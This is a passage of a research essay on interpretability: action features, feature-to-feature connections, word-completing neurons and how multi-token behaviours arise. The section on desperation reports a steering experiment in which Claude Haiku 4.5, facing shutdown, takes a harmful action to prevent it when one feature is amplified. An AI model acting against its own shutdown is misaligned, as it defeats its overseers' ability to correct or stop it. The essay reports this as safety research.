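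The expression (4 + 5) * 3 is harder, because the sum isn't the answer. The model correctly completes it with 27. Features for 4 + 5 are active and by default push the model to say 9. Other features represent the presence of a multiplication, and when they are active too, the features for 4 + 5 still push towards 9 but also activate later features that use 9 as a step towards 27.

In "4 + 5 =", these features look like action features because their activity leads the model to write "9". In the longer expression, they represent an intermediate result that the model never writes. Their activity alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is about to write "9". The researchers traced this expression only once and describe the result as suggestive of a general strategy.

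Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how common such variation is. They removed one feature at a time from the middle of Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed:

Δ(context) = scores without the feature − scores with it

The removed vector always pointed in the same direction, since a decoder column is fixed. The changes in score would also point in one direction in every context if later layers simply passed the vector along, but in different directions if those layers used it differently depending on the text.

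Hoang and colleagues chose two kinds of features. "Value-like" features carry stable information, such as the country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features help with operations whose results depend on the prompt, such as finding an earlier copy of a phrase and repeating the word that followed it. Among roughly 10,600 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in a single direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects that varied within a small number of directions. Of the 239 pointer-like features, three had effects in a single direction and another three had effects that varied within a small number of directions. The rest had no clear pattern.

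Yet these pointer-like features affected the model's answers. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a random list and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine such features reduced its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine equally active features chosen at random left it at 93.6 percent on average. The features helped with the same operation throughout, although it required different tokens each time. Since the experiment removed all nine at once, it doesn't show that each was necessary.

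A feature that causes apologies might promote "Unfortunately" after a complaint about a delivery and "My" after a complaint about a mistake. The tokens it promotes could vary as much as those promoted by a copying feature, so a messy token list is weak evidence against an action role. It isn't evidence for one either, because a feature with no clear function would also have a messy list. A better test would measure whether removing the feature prevents the apology, whichever words the model would have used.

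### Two features for green

One way to understand the output side of a feature that acts mainly through later features is to identify those later features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tried this in a note in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*. They asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and requested a one-word answer. Two transcoder features were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both were most active on text about green, often in computer code, and the tokens with the highest direct logit effects were all related to green. Suppressing one feature changed the model's answer to "Red", but the answer was still "Green" when they suppressed the other.

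To explain the difference, they looked at the connections from each feature to later ones. Their starting point was the virtual weight between an earlier feature i and a later feature j, which is the dot product of i's output vector and j's input vector. (For a feature that writes to several layers, the output vectors for the layers before j are added together first.) A large positive weight means that activity in i would help to activate j. With millions of features, however, many pairs have large weights by chance even though they are never active together. Goel and colleagues therefore used a measure called TWERA, which adjusts the virtual weight V_ij for how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

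TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j]

Here a_i and a_j are the two activities and E is an average over a large sample of text. If the features are never active together, the result is zero however large V_ij is.

The feature that changed the answer about grass was connected to later features for naming colours in several languages. One of these was a "say green" feature, which promotes the word in the output rather than detecting it in the input. The other feature was connected to later ones for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore asked for the hex value of green while suppressing the hex-code feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

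Both features therefore affected the output, but in different contexts. The hex-code feature was active in the grass question without affecting the answer, so someone who tested it only there might have concluded that it just represents the input. A feature that has no effect when steered or ablated on one prompt may still drive the output on others.

Goel and colleagues then checked whether information about later features helps to predict the results of steering. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which suppressing only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. In a group for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", one feature concerned colours in general, another the red-green-blue system, and another the word "blue". Only suppressing the last one changed the answer, from "blue" to "red". They asked the language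 model Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the effective one, and converted the rank of the correct feature to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking gives 0, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The result depended on what Opus could see about each feature:

| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average normalised rank |
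|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and direct logit effect | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating passages alone, Opus did little better than chance. Adding the direct logit effect hardly helped, which is consistent with this measure being less informative for features far from the end of the model. Adding the later features helped more, but the average score with all the information was still closer to chance than to perfect. The test was also small, with only ten groups, and the researchers had chosen them because the features looked alike.

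TWERA counts only connections within a single position, not those that pass through attention, so it cannot show how a feature influences later positions. It also handles inhibition poorly. Because it relies heavily on how often features are active together, it can rank a connection highly even when the underlying weight is tiny.

### Discussing desperation and acting on it

In the same note, Goel and colleagues apply the method to a safety question. They found several features related to desperation with similar activating passages and similar direct logit effects. They tested these features in Claude Haiku 4.5 with a scenario in which an AI assistant about to be shut down could do something harmful to prevent it. Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part.

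Only one of the features made the model take the harmful action when amplified. That feature was connected to later features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. A researcher with only the standard descriptions would have had little reason to choose one feature over another.

This is closer to what Olah and Jermyn had in mind than a feature that promotes "green", because the result was a recognisable behaviour rather than one particular word. But the model normally refused, and showed the behaviour only under steering. Desperation could also lead to many different actions, so amplifying it may have changed the situation the model was responding to, just as the "primary" feature seemed to change the text before it. It is also unclear how long the feature's own effect lasted.

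### Why reconstruction can miss influential features

A dictionary may lack some features that have important effects, because the usual training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't measure what the model does with the result. Suppose the activation at one position contains 10 units of a direction for the topic of the text and 1 unit of a perpendicular direction that determines whether the model refuses a request. Leaving out the topic direction adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the refusal direction adds only 1. If the autoencoder can use only one more active feature, training favours the topic, even if the refusal direction has far more influence on what the model writes.

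In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that the size of a change to a model's activations is a poor guide to its effect. They added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and measured how much the prediction loss changed. The change in loss was only weakly related to the vector's length and could vary by up to a factor of a thousand depending on the vector's direction. An estimate from the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss changes in each direction, was more accurate, especially for small vectors and in later layers.

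They used this to build a gradient sparse autoencoder. It starts from an existing design that keeps only the k most active features at each position and sets the rest to zero. Olmo and colleagues changed how the autoencoder selects those features:

K = TopK(z + β × z ∘ |W_decᵀ ∇L|)

Here K is the set of features that remain active, z contains their activities before selection, ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term estimates how much the loss would change if the autoencoder switched each feature off. The constant β, set to 100,000, determines how much weight this estimate gets. The autoencoder is still trained to rebuild the activation, but it must now do so with features likely to influence the model's predictions.

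In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Olmo and colleagues steered with features from both designs and measured the probability of the tokens that each feature's direct logit effect promotes. On average, the new features raised this probability more than five times as much as the standard ones, and they changed the probabilities of other tokens less. The strongest features in the two dictionaries were about equally powerful. The averages differed because the new dictionary had fewer features with almost no effect on their tokens. Three human raters found the two sets similarly easy to interpret.

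Olmo and colleagues describe features as both representations of what has come before and actions that affect what comes next. They use the word "action" for effects on single tokens, in a model that was already old in 2024. Their results show that the training method affects how many features in a dictionary have a clear output role, so a search may find few action features partly because of how the dictionary was trained. Transcoders could have the same problem if they are also trained only to reduce the size of the reconstruction error. Like most other dictionaries, those trained with the gradient method still describe one position at a time. Olmo and colleagues left open whether better control over tokens would also give better control over more abstract behaviour.

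## Neurons near the end of the model that complete words

The neurons behind Olah and Jermyn's second premise come from a paper that Anthropic published a year before their note. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to make single neurons easier to interpret, so they trained language models with a different activation function. In an ordinary MLP layer, a neuron's activity depends only on its own match with the residual stream. In these models it also depends on the other neurons in the layer. If x lists the matches of all the neurons, then

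SoLU(x) = x ∘ softmax(x)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Large entries suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature carried by one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favours features that have a neuron to themselves. On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that it did so partly by amplifying features that were still spread over many neurons.

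Members of the team then rated several hundred neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that strongly activated it. They counted it as interpretable if one rule covered at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron with one meaning at high activity can have other meanings at low activity.

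### The "stragglers" and "nappies" neurons

Elhage and colleagues found the word-completing neurons in a less systematic exploration of the larger models. One neuron in the last layer fires on the token "st" and raises the score of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" as st|rag|glers. Another fires on "n" and raises the score of "app", the second token of "nappies" (n|app|ies). They call this re-tokenization, which means converting a word that the model represents internally into the tokens it has to write.

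Many neurons in the early layers seem to do the opposite, which the paper calls de-tokenization. One fires on "ing" at the end of Trend|ing, so its activity marks the word "trending" rather than the suffix. Others distinguish between uses of a single token. Three neurons respond to "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them responds to it in English. The argument from symmetry extends this pairing of early and late neurons to longer behaviours.

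Elhage and colleagues interpret the late neurons as extra items in the output vocabulary, available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions. The algebra supports this comparison up to a point. Let r be the residual stream entering the last MLP layer, and c the amount that one unit of the neuron's activity adds to the score of "rag". Leaving out normalisation and every other neuron,

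score of "rag" = (row of W_U for "rag") · r + c × Act(w_in · r)

The first term compares the stream with the vocabulary's pattern for "rag". The second compares it with another pattern, w_in, and a good match raises the score of the same token. So "rag" can score highly both when the next word should mean a piece of cloth and when the next token should be the middle of "stragglers", even if the model represents the two cases quite differently. A real vocabulary item for "stragglers" would produce the whole word in one run of the model, whereas the neuron supplies only one piece, and only after the model has written "st".

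Elhage and colleagues warn that this part of their work was informal. They did not try to be systematic or to compare these models with ordinary ones, and they are not very confident in most of their interpretations. One reason for caution is that when an author sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", far more of the weaker activations came from unrelated text after the normalisation step. The "stragglers" neuron could also respond weakly to unrelated text.

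### One completion in numbers

The following numbers are invented. A story about a sheepdog has reached "went back for the last few st", and the neuron's activity at "st" is 3. Each unit of activity adds 1.5 to the score of "rag", so the neuron adds

3 × 1.5 = 4.5

If the other scores stay the same, the neuron multiplies the odds of "rag" by e^4.5, or about 90. If "rag" would have had a probability of 5 percent without the neuron, its odds rise from about 0.053 (0.05/0.95) to about 4.7, a probability of 83 percent. From a starting probability of 0.1 percent, the same increase in score would bring "rag" to only about 8 percent. The neuron's effect on the probability therefore depends on what the rest of the model has already added to the scores.

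The output vector usually changes other tokens' scores too. If each unit of activity also adds 0.5 to another token's score, that token gains 1.5, and the odds of "rag" against it rise by a factor of e^3, or about 20, instead of 90.

Suppose the sampler draws "rag". The model then runs again with "rag" at the newest position. The neuron that fired on "st" plays no further part in completing the word, so other activity has to raise the score of "glers".

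### A word or a familiar pair of tokens

A neuron that promotes the correct next piece of a word may not depend on any representation of the whole word. For example, when "nappies" is split into n|app|ies, very few words are still possible after "n" and "app", so a model could predict "ies" from those two pieces alone. A neuron that did this would encode a common token sequence, much like "Barack" followed by "Obama", and would work equally well in a model that had no representation of nappies.

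The objection is weaker for the two neurons in the paper because they fire on the first piece of a word. Many words begin with "n" or "st", so a neuron that strongly promoted "app" after every "n" would usually be wrong, and training would tend to correct it. The neurons are therefore probably somewhat sensitive to context, but confirming this would require measuring it.

To test whether a neuron responds to the token or the word, a researcher could keep the word pieces fixed and vary the earlier context. Two sets of prompts would both stop after "n". The first would lead towards "nappies", for instance with a list of things needed to change a baby, and the second towards other words that the tokenizer splits at the same place. If the neuron is about equally active in both sets, it responds to the token and not to the word. If it is active only in the first set, the pair "n" and "app" cannot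 explain its activity. The researcher would then remove the neuron's activity in the first set and check whether the score of "app" falls.

"Nappies" must not appear earlier in the prompt, because attention heads can find a previous copy of a word and repeat the piece that followed. Some prompts about babies should also call for a different word beginning with "n". Otherwise, a neuron that responds to "n" in any text about babies would pass the test.

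Even a neuron that passes doesn't show that the model had settled on "nappies" before it wrote "n". By the rules of probability,

P("app" | context, "n") = P("n" then "app" | context) / P("n" | context)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the word begins in the baby list, "nappies" has a probability of 30 percent and all other words starting with the piece "n" have a combined probability of 10 percent. The token "n" then has a probability of 40 percent, and if the sampler draws it, the correct probability for "app" is 30/40, or 75 percent. In an article about banking, "nappies" might start at 0.01 percent and the other words at 10 percent, so the correct probability for "app" would be about 0.1 percent. Any accurate predictor has to treat the two texts differently after "n", even if it works out the word only when it sees that piece. A researcher would have to examine positions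 before "n" to find out whether the model represented the word earlier.

### What a last-layer neuron can affect

The "stragglers" neuron is in the last MLP layer, so it can affect later text only by changing which token the model writes after "st".

This can be stated exactly. Suppose a researcher switches the neuron off at "st" but adds "rag" to the text anyway. Then

P(later text | "st", "rag", neuron off at "st") = P(later text | "st", "rag")

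The two sides are exactly equal because every computation at later positions has the same inputs in both cases. The neuron can help start the word "stragglers", but once "rag" is in the text, it doesn't affect whether the model finishes the word. By the test that an action feature should affect several tokens, the neuron performs only one step of an action.

A last-layer neuron can still change the scores of many tokens at once. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that fires on text in base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. It raises the scores of random-looking fragments in mixed case and lowers those of common English words. Because the model has only one layer, the neuron has no other effect, so the list of tokens it promotes and suppresses completely describes its output side. Each time it fires, it favours this kind of text in the prediction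 of only one token.

Suppose the context test shows that the "rag" neuron fires only where the word should be "stragglers". The information that distinguishes those contexts must already be in the residual stream at "st" when the last MLP layer reads it. The "rag" neuron is in the last layer, so it cannot pass that information to the next position, and whatever promotes "glers" must also get it from lower layers. Attention heads at "rag" might read a representation of "stragglers" that the model formed at an earlier position, or the lower layers might work out the word again from the context and the two pieces.

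In both cases, any feature that represents the whole word and links its steps must be upstream of these neurons, but there may be no such feature. The "rag" neuron might combine separate clues, such as a story about animals, a grammatical slot for a plural noun and the piece "st", without any feature for "stragglers".

The argument is exact only for the last layer. A neuron one layer lower adds its output before the last attention layer, so attention heads in that layer can carry it to later positions. Most of the neuron's influence may still be on the next token, but a researcher would have to show that by experiment.

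### Whole words in the early layers

Two papers from 2024 found signs that models represent whole words. Both mainly studied Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and focused mostly on words in the model's input.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recover nearby tokens from the residual stream at each position. The tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n|ort|he|astern, none of which means north or east. At the last token of such words, and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current token and the ones before it dropped quickly in the early layers. This did not happen at other kinds of position. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole.

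They then used the size of the drop to list the units in the model's implicit vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B and about 900 for Llama 3 8B. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9 percent of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5 percent of the Llama 3 sequences. Even for Llama 2, the method found less than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the articles. Some of the sequences that weren't words or names were longer expressions, such as "thank you for your understanding". If the model really treats that phrase as a unit, its internal units can be larger than words. But nobody has a list of a model's true units, so it is hard to tell whether such a phrase is a real unit or an error of the method.

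In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the whole-word representation itself. They split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", then compared the residual stream at the last piece with the model's embeddings. By layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80 percent of the time.

MLP layers are important for this. Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5 percent of layers. The share of words they could identify fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference. They also asked the model for capital cities after splitting the countries' names in two. Accuracy was 88 percent with all MLP outputs, 74 percent after random removals, and 41 percent after they removed the outputs that matched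 the country's name. The model therefore seems to use the whole-word representation, although the random removals also lowered accuracy.

Attention has to combine the pieces of a word before an MLP layer can recognise it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) identified part of this mechanism in the first attention layer of GPT-2 without running the model on any text. One term in the attention score depends only on the embeddings of the two tokens, so it can be calculated from the weights for every pair in the vocabulary. For the token "tarian", the best match in one head was "Liber", as in "Libertarian". In another head, the scores separated pairs that form words or names from other pairs with an average accuracy of 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other terms favour nearby tokens regardless of what they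 are, so together the terms direct attention towards nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

A harder case is text in which every character is a separate token. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions in this form. At every layer and position, they recorded the five tokens whose embeddings were closest to the residual stream. Their recovery score for a layer is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear anywhere among those recorded at that layer. The ranges below cover four sets of questions and use the score from each model's best layer.

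| Model | Tokens recovered | Accuracy lost compared with normal text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 points |

All three models rebuild many of the normal tokens, but the amount of recovery doesn't predict how well a model copes. Llama recovered more than Qwen and did far worse. To test whether the recovered words matter, Yang and colleagues removed them from the residual stream. For a token t with output embedding w_t, they changed the stream h at each of its characters to

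h − (h · w_t) w_t

from a chosen layer onwards. Starting in the early layers, this lowered accuracy substantially. Starting later, it had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the words. This may help to explain Llama's poor results, since it recovered only about a quarter of the tokens early on and most of the rest too late to matter.

### From the whole word back to its pieces

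These results are good evidence for de-tokenization, but a model could combine pieces into words when it reads without representing whole words when it writes. Kaplan and colleagues ran two further experiments on writing.

In the first experiment, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of a multi-token word, such as un|h|appiness, and put that vector in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". Although the model had never received such a vector as input, it wrote out the correct word's tokens in order 64 percent of the time when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer's vector produced the correct word.

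So one vector can contain enough information for the model to write several tokens. In the same model, Feucht and colleagues' probes, which are simple classifiers, had trouble identifying a word's tokens from its representation. The model can apparently rebuild the tokens from such a representation, which is what re-tokenization neurons would do. The experiment doesn't identify the neurons involved. It also leaves the vector in the prompt, where attention heads can read it before every token, so it doesn't show that a model can write a word from a representation that was active only once.

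In the second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues added multi-token words to Llama 2's vocabulary as new rows in its embedding and unembedding matrices, so that the model could write each word in one run. They calculated each row from the model's own whole-word representation, then trained the new rows briefly while leaving the original weights unchanged. For comparison, they also built rows from the average of each word's pieces.

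On English Wikipedia, the model's top choice was the correct new token 17.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for the averaged rows. The original model correctly predicted the first piece of these words 32.2 percent of the time, but that task is easier because many words can share a first piece. On Arabic Wikipedia, the two rates were much closer, at 40.2 percent for the new token and 41.3 percent for the original model's prediction of the first piece.

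So for many words, the final residual stream contains enough information to select the whole word before any of its pieces appears in the text. In those cases, a word-completing neuron would be carrying out a choice that the model could have made one token earlier. However, the training run fitted the new rows to the task, so a row can use information that the original model never used to choose a word.

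### The return to single neurons in 2026

In 2022, readable neurons seemed to require an unusual activation function, so the "stragglers" neuron might have been a product of the models in which it was found. Work in 2026 on ordinary models makes that less likely. Cammarata points out that an automated OpenAI project in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B is far higher, partly because of better tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate also depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single function.

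The earlier figures were low partly because automated tools can miss what a neuron does when they use only the text before it fires, and this applies directly to word-completing neurons. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to have unrelated functions. Many of the seemingly unrelated cases were places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Similarly, an automated description of what activates the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found in a Llama model doesn't mention John, the token it adds. Such a tool could make a word-completing neuron seem just as incoherent, especially if the neuron promoted the same piece in several different words.

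Weak, unrelated activity has also become less of a worry, at least for one model. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a Qwen model have most of their effect when their activity is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model using these descriptions was 95 percent accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. Most neurons had one function or one that far outweighed the rest, but some were polysemantic.

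Others doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, said that less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's computation can be explained. Neither criticism rules out a neuron that completes "stragglers", but even a readable neuron may explain very little of what the model does when it writes the word.

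A model's choice between two words can depend on many neurons, though only a small fraction of the total. Arora and colleagues studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between "does" and "do". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. The preference remained when the researchers set every other neuron to its average activity, but almost disappeared when they did the same to these 200. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

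A word-completing neuron is therefore probably one of many contributors to the next piece. Removing the "rag" neuron might leave "rag" as the most likely token even if the neuron does what Elhage and colleagues propose. The context test should record both whether the model still writes the word and how much the token's score changes, because a change in score can reveal a small contribution.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion article, describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. It reports that the output vectors of selected neurons steer open models about as well as trained vectors do. The description fits the "stragglers" neuron, because its output vector always promotes "rag" and its input vector determines when the neuron is active. However, steering tests only the output vector, because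 the researcher chooses where to add it without using the input vector. A neuron may therefore normally affect only the next token, even if steering with its output vector produces a long behaviour.

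## How a behaviour can extend over several tokens

Every feature, like a word-completing neuron, directly affects only the next token. Yet models write apologies, lists and proofs, which take many runs of the model, one for each token. For one feature to cause such a behaviour, its influence must reach the later runs or it must become active again in each of them. It is also possible that no single feature is responsible.

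Suppose the shop's model is answering a customer whose parcel is late and writes "We are very sorry for the delay", with one token per word. Let p be the last position before the reply. The model could produce this phrase in three ways.

In repeated activation, an apology feature is active at p and again at "We", "are", "very" and so on. The model recomputes it each time from the complaint and the fact that the apology is unfinished. The feature's output vector is always the same, so it cannot promote a different word at each position by itself. Later layers have to combine it with the current word. For example, the apology feature and the word "very" together raise the score of "sorry".

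In stored activation, the apology feature is active only at p. Attention heads at "We", "are" and the later words read from p, and each time they retrieve the information that an apology is under way. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes using this route to make a model reason in a structured way, by changing the keys and values of certain tokens once, before the model writes. Stored activity can therefore shape a long reply, although in this case researchers inserted it.

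In a token chain, the model has no feature that represents the apology as a whole. A feature at p responds to the complaint and raises the score of "We". Once "We" is in the text, a different feature responds to it and raises the score of "are", another responds to "are" and raises the score of "very", and so on to the end of the phrase.

### Chains of features in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found token chains in a one-layer transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on its 512 MLP neurons and noticed groups of features that activate one another through the text. They compared these groups to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a finite number of states according to fixed rules.

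One group has two features and produces variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, which programmers write in capitals with underscores between the words. If each word is one token, it works like this:

1. The text ends with "ARRAY". A feature that is active on text in capitals raises the score of the underscore.
2. The sampler draws the underscore. At this new position, a second feature, which is active on underscores, raises the scores of words in capitals.
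3. The sampler draws "MAX", which activates the capitals feature again.
4. The capitals feature raises the score of another underscore, and the cycle continues.

Neither feature needs to represent the complete name. The pair also doesn't count the words, so the name ends whenever the sampler draws a token outside the cycle, such as a space.

The simplest group is a single feature for base64 code. It promotes fragments of base64, which activate it again at the next position, so it is both a token chain and a case of repeated activation. At the other extreme, a series of features in one of the larger dictionaries seems to have memorised part of the legal phrase "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in common software licences.

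Bricken and colleagues point out that the model learned each of these features to predict text, not to work with the others, and that the features interact because the text has regular patterns. They suggest that reinforcement learning might be different, since a model that trains on its own output could develop features adapted to one another through the tokens they produce.

Chains appeared partly because the model is a one-layer transformer. Its only MLP layer is also its last, so stored activation is impossible for these features. The examples show that chains exist, but not how common they are in deeper models.

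### Removing the feature and interrupting the phrase

Ablation can help to tell the three mechanisms apart, provided the researcher controls the text. If the model writes freely after an ablation, one changed word can change everything that follows, whichever mechanism is at work. It is better to keep the original phrase in place, remove the feature's activity at a single position k, and measure how much each later word x_j loses:

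Δ_j(k) = log P(x_j | earlier text) − log P(x_j | earlier text, feature removed at k)

Suppose the relevant activity adds 1 to the log probability of each of the seven words. Under repeated activation, removing the apology feature at p affects only "We", because the model computes the feature again at the next position. The log probability of the phrase falls by 1, which makes the phrase about 2.7 times less likely. Reducing it by the full 7, which makes the phrase e^7 or about 1,100 times less likely, requires removing the feature at all seven positions.

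Under stored activation, removing the feature at p causes the full drop of 7, because every later word depends on the activation stored there. Removing it elsewhere has no effect because it is active only at p. In a token chain, removing the feature that is active on "very" lowers only the probability of "sorry". The rest of the chain works as before because "sorry" is still in the text.

This test distinguishes stored activation from the other two mechanisms, but it does not distinguish those two from each other. One clue is whether the same feature is active at every position. Another test is to interrupt the phrase by following "We are very" with an unrelated word, such as "Tuesday".

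A chain should break when the newest token is "Tuesday", because the feature that promotes "sorry" responds to "very". Under repeated activation, the apology feature becomes active at "Tuesday" as well, because the complaint is still in the text and the apology is unfinished. It then pushes the model back towards apologising, perhaps in different words. Under stored activation, the behaviour can also continue, because attention heads at "Tuesday" can still read from position p.

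| Mechanism | Feature removed at one position, phrase kept in place | Unrelated word inserted midway |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated activation | Only the next word becomes less likely | The apology resumes |
| Stored activation | Many later words become less likely, but only if the position is p | The apology resumes |
| Token chain | Only the next word becomes less likely | The apology breaks off |

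These predictions are for pure cases. An apology feature that is active only on apologetic words, as the base64 feature is active only on base64, would be inactive at "Tuesday" and look like a chain. Attention to "very" one position back might activate a feature in a chain despite a single inserted word, so longer interruptions are worth testing too. The complaint could also start a new chain from the beginning. Attention can read any feature below the last MLP layer, so a feature that is active at every position may also have some stored effect.

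Memorised passages seem to depend partly on the words that trigger them and partly on the words already written. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes interventions on the residual stream at the trigger words. Only some words in the passage depended on those positions, and the share fell as the passage went on, which suggests that the positions don't store the whole passage. The trigger may start the passage, with the words already written increasingly determining what comes next.

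### Which mechanisms involve an action feature

Stored activation would be the clearest case of a high-level action feature. In such a case, a feature is active before the first word of an apology, for example, and removing it at that one position changes many later words. The feature can't be a response to the apology's words, because they are not in the text yet.

A feature that activates repeatedly can also qualify, but only if it is active at p, before the apology begins, and stays active because an apology is due rather than because the model has already written "very sorry".

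A token chain contains no high-level action feature, however long the behaviour lasts, because each feature contributes only one step. Bricken and colleagues do say that every feature in their one-layer model can be seen as an "action feature" as well as an input feature, but they mean that each one makes certain next tokens more likely. Someone monitoring the model could use activity at p to anticipate an entire apology under stored activation, but only the word "We" in a chain.

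### Options in reinforcement learning

None of this says when an action should stop. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards what to do, has a definition that includes this. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action with three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option can start.
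- π, the policy, gives the probability of each single-step action in each state.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Their example is opening a door. The option is available when a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so β = 1 everywhere.

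For a language model, the state is the text so far and a single-step action is the next token. An apology for a delay could start after a complaint, and its termination probability β would be low until the model had written "delay" and high afterwards. If β were instead 0.05 after every token, the apology would last 20 tokens on average. A neuron that completes a word is at most a one-step option, while a formal tone has a β of zero until the reply ends. The termination condition therefore distinguishes actions from lasting tendencies such as a formal tone.

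Unlike the agents that Sutton and colleagues had in mind, a transformer language model cannot pick an option at random and follow it without leaving any sign of the choice in the text. The text so far fixes all the model's internal activity, and randomness enters only when the sampler draws a token, so two runs with identical text cannot be in the middle of different options. This also means a later position could in principle recompute whatever an earlier one stored, so repeated and stored activation are two ways of doing the same job.

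Some researchers build options directly into language-model agents. In *HiPER* (2026), the agent chooses a subgoal as well as a specific action at each turn. Olah and Jermyn ask whether anything similar develops inside a model that nobody designed that way.

### Options inside models that predict actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for option-like units in sequence models trained to predict one step at a time. The tasks involved movement, not language. In one, an agent on a 7 by 7 grid had to step on coloured cells in a certain order while avoiding walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to do the same on a smaller grid by controlling its eight joints.

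Kobayashi and colleagues trained the models on recordings of what expert agents observed and did, without the agents' goals or rewards. The grid model was a transformer, and the ant model was a recurrent network, which carries a running state forward instead of reading earlier positions through attention.

Each task consisted of subgoals: a pair of colours on the grid, or a single colour for the ant. In the grid model, linear probes could identify the current subgoal from the residual stream, and became more certain as the agent's moves revealed where it was going. The team then trained a matrix U for each subgoal, which changes the stream h to

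h + U h

at every step while it is switched on. Switching these controllers on in the right order made the models solve new tasks with a high success rate. The grid models had learned from sequences of three subgoals, and the test had six. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network. Probes could still read the subgoal near the end, but controllers placed there worked less well, another case in which information was easy to decode without being a good means of control.

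So far, the researchers had supplied the subgoals. Next they kept the model fixed and added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to choose the controllers without any labels. It represents the current controller by a code z and updates it at each step t:

z_t = β_t ∘ z̃_t + (1 − β_t) ∘ z_{t−1}

Here z̃_t is a newly proposed code and β_t is a switch with a value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the old controller and a value near 1 replaces it. The metacontroller was trained to improve the model's predictions of the agent's actions, and during training it had access to the entire sequence, including the future. The switch learned to act as a termination condition, staying near 0 and jumping towards 1 when the agent moved on to its next subgoal, though nothing in the training explicitly penalised frequent switching.

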